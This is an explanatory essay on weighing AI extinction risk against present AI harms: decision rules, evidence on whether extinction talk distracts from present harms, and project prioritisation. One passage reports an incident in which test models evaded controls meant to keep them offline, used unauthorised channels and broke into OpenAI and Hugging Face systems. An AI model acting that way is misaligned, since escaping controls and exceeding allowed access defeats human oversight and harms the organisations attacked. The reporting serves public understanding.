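Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks that very large stakes change how much evidence we should demand. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, was answering an editorial in the journal Nature which had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. His argument runs roughly as follows:

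1. We can make two kinds of mistake about a danger. We can raise a false alarm, or we can miss a real threat.
2. When one mistake costs much more than the other, we should guard harder against the costlier one. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients, because missing a heart attack is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse.
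3. Missing a real threat of extinction would cost eight billion lives, far more than a false alarm.
4. So people who want to set the threat aside need to be extremely sure, and people who want it taken seriously need much less evidence.

Price offers commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident for every ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher, and even the sceptical group's 0.12% is 12,000 times higher. A single flight is hardly comparable to a century of AI development, but a better comparison would have to raise the limit 12,000-fold before even the sceptical group's estimate fell within it.

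This is a good argument against the Nature editorial. Dismissing the danger would take extraordinary confidence when leading scientists in the field disagree about it, and Price asks whether the people who dismiss it have allowed for the chance that they are mistaken. The argument is much less useful for setting a budget, because "taking a risk seriously" could mean hiring ten researchers or halting an industry. The third step also holds better for some responses than for others. Investigating a false alarm does little harm, but stopping AI development because of one could mean losing people whom new medicines would have saved. The more harm a response could do, the stronger the evidence we should require for it.

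For a long time Gowers avoided reading about extinction risk, partly because he feared discovering moral duties he would rather not have. He eventually decided that with so much at stake, his uncertainty was a reason to think harder about the risk. This is a modest step, and someone can take it without accepting any particular estimate of the risk's probability.

### New evidence from 2026

How far a piece of evidence should move us depends on how much more likely we were to see it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose an event is three times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't (an invented figure). Someone who began at 20% should then move to about 43%, and someone who began at 0.12% to about 0.36%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

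The Hugging Face intrusion in July was such an event. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to test how good they were at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. They were pursuing a goal from the test, but in ways that OpenAI called misaligned. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

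The intrusion raises the probability of a catastrophe. Safety researchers had long predicted that capable systems would break rules to reach a narrow goal, and hundreds of agents did so together against a real target. But Dubach warns against confusing what the models did with what the system around them permitted, and OpenAI had permitted a lot. The defence also eventually worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's AI-assisted monitoring picked out the attack from the daily noise. The intrusion is strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents for days, but much weaker evidence that such a loss would end in extinction.

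METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supplied evidence in the other direction in October 2026, when its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic had raised its own rating of that risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. METR also considered the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and wasn't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

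The review lowers the probability of a catastrophe from the models of mid-2026, but it barely changes Hubinger's estimate, which is about their successors. He too rates the risk from present models as low. And the reason METR gave may not last. In a later report, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing the research. If models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, faster progress means they will be able to sooner.

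### One choice, several rules

Even people who agreed on a probability would need a rule for acting on it. Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programmes:

- *The hospital programme* repairs software that will otherwise certainly kill 10,000 patients this year.
- *The AI programme* addresses a 5% chance that AI will kill all 8.2 billion people ten years from now. It lowers that chance by one in 100,000, from 5% to 4.999%.

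The expected death toll from the AI catastrophe is 410 million, 41,000 times the number of deaths the software will cause. But the AI programme removes only a tiny fraction of that danger, and the rules assign different values to that reduction.

| Rule | Which programme it favours |
|---|---|
| Expected value | AI, by 82,000 lives to 10,000 |
| Ignore any effect less likely than 1 in 10,000 | Hospital |
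| Risk aversion about one's own impact | Hospital |
| Risk aversion about what happens to the world | AI, by more than expected value does |
| Make the worst possible outcome as good as possible | Neither, since everyone might die either way |
| Don't let uncertainty excuse inaction | Neither, but doubts about the 5% can't rule out the AI programme |
| Discount future lives by 7% a year | AI, by about 42,000 lives to 10,000 |
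| The same discount, with the catastrophe 50 years away | Hospital, by 10,000 lives to about 2,800 |

### Expected value and fanaticism

The 82,000 lives are 0.00001 × 8.2 billion. Many people distrust this kind of calculation because of the conclusions it can lead to. For example, a stranger might ask for your wallet and promise to save a trillion trillion lives by magic in return. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he can, the expected value of handing over the wallet is a trillion lives. If you lower the probability, he can offset that by promising to save more lives.

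Philosophers call this case *Pascal's mugging*, and they call a rule *fanatical* if it always prefers a tiny chance of something good enough to a certain good, however large that certain good is. Expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, so the objection applies to longtermist calculations with 10⁴⁵ future lives. Counting only people alive today avoids the objection because at most 8.2 billion lives are at stake, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all is worth less than a hundredth of a life.

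Ignoring very small probabilities, the obvious solution, creates a problem of its own, which the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have illustrated. Suppose you can save 10,000 people for certain, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving 100,000 instead. You would probably accept. Now repeat the offer, each time multiplying the lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 1,000 swaps you have about one chance in 23,000 of saving an unimaginable number of people, and otherwise you save nobody. You must either accept every swap and end up a fanatic, or stop somewhere and say that at that point a slightly lower probability matters more than ten times as many lives.

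We can take a 5% or 10% estimate seriously without solving this puzzle. Five per cent is the chance of rolling a one on a twenty-sided die, and few people would board an aircraft with those odds of crashing. Price likewise replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Even 0.12% is about one in 830, and people insure their homes against less likely events.

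The AI programme's assumed effect is only one in 100,000, however, and a single donor's would be smaller still. A government that ignored every effect below one in 10,000 would reject the programme even though the danger itself is large. It would also reject 1,000 such programmes if it judged them one at a time, although together they could cut the risk by a percentage point and save 82 million expected lives. That is a good reason to apply any cut-off to the danger or to the policy as a whole, not to each contribution. It doesn't show that each contribution really is one in 100,000, which is another guess.

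### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight than expected value does. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of this kind of risk aversion. In one simple version, you start with the value of the worst outcome and add the possible gain multiplied by the square of its probability. The result depends on which outcomes you consider.

If the government cares about its own impact, the worst outcome is that its money saves nobody. The hospital programme is certain to save 10,000 people, so squaring its probability leaves its value at 10,000 lives. The AI programme has a one in 100,000 chance of saving 8.2 billion people, and squaring that chance reduces its value to less than one life.

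If the government cares about what happens to the world, the worst outcome is that everyone dies. The AI programme raises the chance of avoiding this from 95% to 95.001%. Squaring those chances gives 90.25% and about 90.2519%, and the difference is worth roughly 156,000 lives, nearly twice the expected value of 82,000. The hospital programme's value falls to about 9,000 lives, because it only helps people in the long run if there is no catastrophe.

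Risk aversion alone does not justify prioritizing certain harms over uncertain ones. A donor may reasonably want to know that her money did some good. A government has less excuse for wanting this, because it is supposed to serve its citizens, and they care whether they live, not whether government spending was the reason.

### Precaution

The strictest form of precaution, which seems suited to extinction risks, compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. It can't decide between the two programmes, because AI might still kill everybody after either one. It would favour only a measure that made the catastrophe impossible, almost regardless of that measure's drawbacks.

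The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992, contains a weaker and more useful principle. When serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. So the lack of a proven probability is no reason to spend nothing on AI safety, though whether the AI programme is cost-effective still depends on guesses. The principle also covers some present harms. A regulator needn't wait for proof that a chatbot drives children to suicide before requiring safeguards.

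### Time and uncertainty

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the 82,000 lives that the AI programme saves in ten years' time count as about 42,000 today. The rate matters far more over a century. At 7%, one death now would outweigh more than 800 deaths a century from now.

It makes sense to discount money this way because people may be richer later, so an extra dollar will do less for them, and because a dollar invested today will grow. Neither reason applies to lives. A child who dies in 2126 loses as much as one who dies in 2026, and many philosophers reject any discount based only on the date.

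Discounting for uncertainty is different because it reflects the chance that a benefit never arrives. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government used a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility that humanity won't be there to benefit. At that rate, a life a century from now still counts for about 90% of a life today. Thorstad's doubt that humanity will last long enough for astronomical numbers of future lives is also a reason to discount for uncertainty.

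The two are easy to confuse because both reduce a future benefit by a percentage each year. Multiplying by a 5% chance of catastrophe, or by a one-in-100,000 chance that a programme prevents it, already accounts for that uncertainty. Discounting the lives again because the future is hard to predict would count it twice.

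## Whether attention to extinction takes attention from present harms

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. Many critics fear that societies are making this trade-off without noticing, because an hour that journalists or lawmakers spend on extinction is an hour they don't spend on problems such as faulty hospital software. The hypothesis is about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it regardless of how likely extinction is.

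### How critics put it

The claim that attention to extinction takes attention from present harms became popular in June 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction. Nature published one version in an editorial against doomsday talk. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that such talk encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that the talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. Price and Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), counting Nature among the critics who want to push the subject of extinction aside or into the distant future.

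Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said that month that people were using "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. In an interview carried by Malay Mail (2023), she put her hopes in privacy laws, labour organising and demands from the people most at risk. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, thought the "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from tractable problems they could start on immediately. Jecker and her colleagues also blame the reporters who invite such predictions, according to the University of Washington. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds a different worry, that people will come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse.

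If Raji is right, distraction could happen even if everyone were sincere, because people can only attend to so much at once. Whittaker and Nature's editorial also suggest that companies gain from the distraction. Even if they do, that doesn't prove that anyone is paying less attention to biased software.

### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues turned claims like these into an explicit argument:

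1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - Hype and investment increase.
   - Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
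3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt every part of the first premise. They think ChatGPT more simply explains both the worry and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement. They accept that executives who push for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but attribute that influence to the executives' wealth and power. Tobacco and energy companies used theirs too, usually to play risks down.

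They found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. In 2024, Google took its image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would discourage discussion of those risks. Frightening the public is also a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation.

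In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The argument that attention to extinction takes attention from present harms would lead us to expect the opposite.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands. Even if all four effects occurred, attention to one danger need not take attention from another, and rules for present systems may reduce both dangers. They allow that some distraction could occur, but judge the argument as a whole "largely unsupported".

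Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on extinction risk and would benefit from this conclusion. Some of the examples are also weak, since one governor's decisions can't show how politicians in general behave.

The examples are also out of date. Swoboda and colleagues published the paper in a journal in March 2026, but the evidence in their earlier version stops in 2024. Since then, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have taken their warnings to the UN Security Council, and three American states have passed laws on the most powerful models. These events make it easier to argue that companies and politicians focus on future risks, so more depends on the second premise.

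Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research centre on AI's social effects, gives a reason to think that attention to extinction takes attention from present harms. In the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, she points out that when OpenAI calls for regulation, it asks for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which would leave out everything the company already sells. Swoboda and colleagues considered this kind of distraction possible in theory, but in 2024 they didn't see it among political leaders.

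### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The best experimental evidence is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They took real news headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Each participant saw one of these:

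- five headlines about existential risks
- five about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation
- five about AI's benefits
- no headlines at all

Participants then rated the risks. The 3,000 Americans in Study 1 rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they separated the two in Study 2, asking 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The 4,800 Americans in Study 3 answered all three questions.

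The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read about existential risks, compared with people who saw no headlines. An asterisk marks the changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
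| AI's capability of causing immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading headlines about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing it. These headlines didn't consistently make them less worried about present harms, and in Study 1 made them slightly more worried. Participants thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

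The −0.42 in Study 2 is awkward because it is what we would expect if the distraction hypothesis were true. It was clearly significant before the correction. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. After the correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 below which researchers usually call a result significant. A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

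A result that misses an arbitrary cut-off by 0.001 is still some evidence. Two other results weaken that evidence. The same study found a rise in how likely people thought immediate harms were, though that could also be chance. Study 3, which was larger and asked each person to rate more statements, found no fall in impact. The drop was most likely due to chance or very small, but a small effect could still add up with repeated exposure.

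Participants in these experiments read five headlines once, whereas someone who followed the news in September 2026 read about extinction for weeks. The participants came from an online panel and answered between February and June 2024, more than two years before Coxon resigned.

The ratings are also a weak test of distraction because participants could give every risk a ten, while an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. It is hard to believe they would do so after thinking carefully about everyone dying, so the scale probably measured a general sense of alarm.

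Still, the study changed the debate. Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, welcomed it as a chance to admit he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He separates the claim that extinction risk distracts individuals from present harms, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the claim that it distracts the campaign groups that influence policy, and he doesn't think the evidence supports either. In his view, the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

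### What moves people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues made 1,063 Americans choose between short messages about AI. In October 2025, each participant saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

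Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last of the six themes. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI's risks, and they say warnings of extinction moved them to act. They suggest that most people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. They propose campaigning on jobs and children instead, to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. If they succeed, present harms will draw attention to extinction risk without losing attention themselves.

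Google search data fit their results. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with news of suicides linked to chatbots.

So extinction competed only weakly for the public's attention, at least until 2025, but it could still distract officials. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide policy. A minister who hears about extinction from executives every week could neglect the harms of hiring software even if her voters never think about extinction.

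### News coverage

Newspapers give a rough idea of what journalists consider important. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 12,385 that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories, though an article could fall into several.

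In the United States, 37% of these articles covered economic, social or environmental harms, 31% covered malicious use, 20% covered discrimination or toxic content, and 20% covered the safety and failures of AI systems. The last category includes both extinction and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so extinction's share must be smaller than 20%. Within this category, right-leaning outlets focused more on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets focused more on unreliable systems.

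Extinction clearly didn't dominate the news in those years. But Allaham and colleagues give one figure for the whole period, so we can't tell whether coverage of discrimination fell after the warnings of spring 2023. They also left out articles behind paywalls, and coverage in September 2026 may have been very different.

### Laws

Grunewald reviewed the early evidence in late 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on that review. The most important evidence was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers, even though concern about extinction had surged that spring. President Trump later rescinded the order, so it shows what one government paid attention to but not what protection people have now.

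Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is evidence to the contrary. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one dealt with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those governments do their part.

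For the United States, there is now a fuller count. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents on AI, including proposed and enacted laws, from January 2020 to January 2026. These are some of the risks they looked for:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that set out detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
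| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The danger that most worries Hubinger, an AI that pursues its own goals, appears in fewer than 6% of the documents. Discrimination appears in more than twice as many, and privacy in almost five times as many. But dangerous capabilities and mass harm each appear more often than discrimination does, so attention is more evenly divided if every catastrophic risk is counted, and not only rogue AI. Worse jobs get about as little attention as rogue AI, so attention to extinction can't have been the main reason they appear so rarely in these documents.

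Hung and colleagues counted mentions, which don't measure protection. They also left out general laws, such as those that already forbid employers to discriminate, whatever tools they use. They don't break the count down by year, so it can't show whether one concern took attention from another.

State laws are a better test of West's worry. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will add yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws won't help Derek Mobley, because Workday's hiring software isn't a frontier model.

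Distraction might explain that limit on what the laws cover, but other things could too. It would count as distraction only if lawmakers had dropped or weakened a law on something like hiring software because they were busy with frontier models. California's record doesn't look like that. Newsom approved rules on deepfakes before the state had any law on catastrophic risk, in the same year that he vetoed the first attempt at one.

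The delay to the European Union's AI Act may look like the best evidence that attention to extinction distracts from present harms. The Act places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring and policing. In July 2026 an amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. People who apply for jobs through biased software will therefore wait longer for protection, at a time when extinction is widely discussed.

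But the European Commission gave other reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and that it wanted to make the rules simpler and cheaper to follow. Companies had also lobbied for relief, so the stated reasons may not have been the real ones, but lobbying about costs works just as well on politicians who aren't thinking about superintelligence. The same amendment that delayed protection against some present harms also added protection against others. It banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

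### Money

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned in October 2023 that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and lawmakers' attention. Her own organisation's grants that year don't support the claim about resources. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave it a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, which raised Ford's yearly support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's yearly support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

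These grants, which Grunewald's review included, make it hard to believe that funding for present harms stopped as soon as extinction became news, but they can't show more than that. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so staff may have planned some of these before the warnings of 2023. The grants might also have been larger if nobody had talked about extinction. They were made three years ago, before the companies' own employees began calling for a slowdown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists funding among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open, along with expertise, regulators' attention and how institutions set their agendas.

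### A quarrel about status

The claim that attention to extinction distracts from present harms persists despite weak evidence, yet people rarely make similar claims about other problems. Hardly anyone tells a campaigner against hospital infections that she is distracting the public from surgical errors. News about one often makes people more interested in the other, and the same campaigners tend to care about both.

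In AI, the best-known people on each side are opponents. A television programme that invites someone to warn about extinction also presents that person as an authority, and viewers may then trust them on other questions too. If Gebru thinks the guest is wrong about AI in general, she has reason to object even if the programme takes no airtime from reports on facial recognition. On this explanation, the camps are competing over who counts as an expert, though they describe it as a competition between dangers. That would also explain why someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who worries about both extinction and present harms, can talk about one without seeming to abandon the other.

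Status is probably only part of it. If reporters kept asking a seismologist about a prophecy that her city would fall into the sea on Friday, she might well call it a distraction from unsafe buildings, even if she weren't jealous of the prophet. People who consider extinction from AI imaginary are in her position, and they think any time spent on it is wasted. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% would think it justified to move some attention away from present harms. Their underlying disagreement is about how likely extinction is, and evidence about distraction can't resolve that.

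Coxon's resignation would be a good test of whether attention to extinction takes attention from present harms, because its timing had nothing to do with hiring software or facial recognition. Researchers could count articles, parliamentary questions and committee hearings about discrimination, fraud and lost work in the months before and after September 2026, and compare them with the earlier trend. A clear fall would support the distraction hypothesis. If the numbers held steady or rose while talk of extinction surged, the extra attention must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from other global dangers. Richards and colleagues warned in 2023 that concern about AI extinction could draw attention from climate change and pandemics.

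Testing whether work on extinction risk takes money from work on present harms would require a longer funding record, with separate yearly totals for each kind of work from the same foundations and government agencies since about 2020. To test the effect on officials, researchers could brief a random half of a group of legislative staff on extinction risk, then ask the whole group to divide a fixed number of hearing days among AI's dangers and unrelated subjects. Unlike the participants who rated headlines, the staff could give a day to extinction only by taking it from something else.

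## Deciding where further effort should go

A legislator with one free hearing day could spend it on superintelligence or on hiring software. She shouldn't automatically choose the worse danger, because many people may already be working on it, or it may be too late to prevent, while the lesser danger may have nobody working on it.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The chief has to judge *marginal effort*, meaning the next unit of money, time or attention, as opposed to all that people spend on a problem. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*, a guide to choosing a career, breaks this judgement into three parts:

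- *Scale:* how much better would the world be if people solved the problem?
- *Neglectedness:* how little money and work does the problem already get?
- *Tractability* (80,000 Hours calls it solvability): how much of the problem would people solve if they doubled their effort?

The three multiply together. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, funders spend $10 million a year on it, and doubling the spending would prevent 1% of the deaths. The extra $10 million would save 1,000 lives, at $10,000 each. If funders already spent $1 billion and doubling it still prevented only 1% of the deaths, each life would cost $1 million.

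A problem can be huge and neglected and still be a poor choice, because neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for avoiding the problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes study its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to slow.

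Neglectedness matters because of *diminishing returns*. People usually take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large funders have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest ways to save a life now cost about $3,000. As a rough rule, 80,000 Hours expects progress to be ten times harder on a problem that receives ten times the resources. A field with fewer than 100 people can be an exception, because newcomers may make one another more productive.

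AI safety is less neglected than it was. According to rough figures in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on a forum for effective altruists, the main funders gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. If progress depends on yearly spending, an extra dollar now achieves about a third of what it would have in 2025. The drop is probably smaller for research, which also builds on work funded in earlier years.

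For comparison, ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur launched Humanity AI in October 2025 to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education and labour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That averages $100 million a year, an eighteenth of the $1.8 billion, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more neglected societal harms are. Humanity AI is only one programme, and courts, regulators and trade unions also work on those harms. AI companies also fund their own safety research, and some of the $1.8 billion will go to present harms, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people.

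These amounts could soon change again. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (KSL) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. If just 1% of that went to AI safety each year, annual funding would rise by $1.1 billion. Anyone who chose a cause five years ago because nobody funded it should check whether it is still unfunded.

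The result also depends on how broadly people define each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. Fighting malaria, for example, looks better than improving global health. Someone could favor present harms by comparing "getting police to check facial matches" with "preventing every AI catastrophe", or favor catastrophic risk by comparing "testing whether new models resist being switched off" with "ending discrimination". A fair comparison uses two problems of similar breadth, or two actual projects.

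### Two projects

Suppose two projects cost the same (the numbers are invented):

- *Project A* lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8.3 billion people alive, that averts 8,300 expected deaths.
- *Project B* repairs faulty AI that sends ambulances to the wrong addresses. It will certainly prevent 500 deaths.

By expected value, A is 16.6 times better, even without counting future generations. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, so A's true effect could be much larger or smaller. The two projects tie when A lowers the risk by 500 ÷ 8.3 billion, or about 6 in 100 million.

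| True cut in extinction risk | Expected deaths A averts | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | A |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,300 | A |
| 1 in 10 million | 830 | A |
| 6 in 100 million | about 500 | Tie |
| 1 in 100 million | 83 | B |

An error that large is easy to make. Suppose A's designers put the total risk at 20%, as the worried group did in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, and expect to remove one part in 200,000 of it, which gives their figure of one in a million. If the sceptical group's 0.12% is right, removing the same share averts only 50 expected deaths, and B is ten times better.

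A might also do nothing. David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, quoted by 80,000 Hours, estimates that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously tested social programmes have little or no effect. If A has a 25% chance of working as planned and otherwise does nothing, it still averts 2,075 deaths in expectation, which is more than B. A averts fewer than B only if its chance of working is below 6%.

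Worse, A could backfire. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more profitable, which might speed up the race to build dangerous systems. If backfiring would raise the risk by as much as A was meant to lower it, B becomes the better choice once the chance of backfiring exceeds 47%. If the damage would be ten times the intended benefit, a chance of about 9% is enough.

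People don't always notice when a project backfires. Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders what prison was like, seemed to work because participants later committed fewer crimes than before. But similar young people who never took part improved more. One state institute estimated that each dollar spent on the programme caused over $200 of harm through extra crime. Researchers discovered the harm by comparing the two groups, which nobody can do with extinction because there is only one humanity. B could backfire too, but the ambulance service would probably find out within weeks.

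Some people will want to give B extra weight for injustice. Perhaps the company that sold the ambulance software hid a fault it knew about, which makes the 500 deaths worse than deaths from an accident nobody could have foreseen. On the original estimates, B matches A only if each of those deaths counts as much as 16.6 ordinary ones. But a company that recklessly caused extinction would also wrong its victims, and giving both sets of deaths the same extra weight leaves A's lead unchanged.

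Harms short of death also count. If B prevents lasting injuries that are each a hundredth as bad as a death, it has to prevent 780,000 of them to match A, or 78,000 if each is a tenth as bad. A might prevent such harms too, because work against extinction could also prevent smaller disasters.

None of these changes has to be extreme if several apply at once:

| Change, added to those above it | A | B |
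|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 8,300 | 500 |
| A achieves a quarter of its estimated effect | 2,075 | 500 |
| A has a 20% chance of doing equal harm instead | 1,245 | 500 |
| B's deaths count double because of the injustice | 1,245 | 1,000 |
| B also prevents 50,000 injuries, each a hundredth as bad as a death | 1,245 | 1,500 |

Each of these changes alone leaves A ahead, but together they put B ahead. So a sixteenfold lead is not very secure when one of the estimates is a guess. 80,000 Hours considers even a thirtyfold difference between two problems close, and becomes reasonably confident only when the difference reaches about a hundredfold.

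The same advisers say that the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. A gifted discrimination lawyer might therefore do more good by staying in her job than by becoming a mediocre AI safety researcher, even if the average safety researcher does more good than the average lawyer. A large group has less reason to choose only one problem, because each person it adds to a problem contributes less than the one before, and at some point the next person will do more good on another problem.

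Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the AI safety field to compare research in roughly this way, ranking projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent without automatically putting catastrophic risks first. They suspect that work on catastrophes won't rank higher, but their method doesn't depend on that. Someone who accepts the original estimates for A and B could use it to put A first.

### Who is choosing

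Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that accountability is mainly about justice for people AI has harmed, which isn't the same as reducing harm. A driver who knocks down a cyclist has a stronger duty to help than a passer-by, because the driver caused the injury.

For this reason, different people may rightly choose different projects even if they agree on every number:

- *A company* must first deal with the harm and danger it creates. The firm that sold the ambulance software should pay for B. A company training a frontier model has a similar duty not to endanger everyone, and it can't buy its way out of that duty by giving money to hospitals.
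- *A government* has to protect its citizens' rights as well as their lives, so it can't close the courts to pay for A. It is also the only one of the four that can force companies to make their models safer, often at little cost to its own budget.
- *A charity* that has harmed nobody is freer to follow the numbers. But if it raised money for victims of deepfakes, it owes it to its donors to spend the money on them.
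- *A researcher* can reasonably consider what she is good at. If her earlier work made models more dangerous, she also has a special reason to help make them safer.

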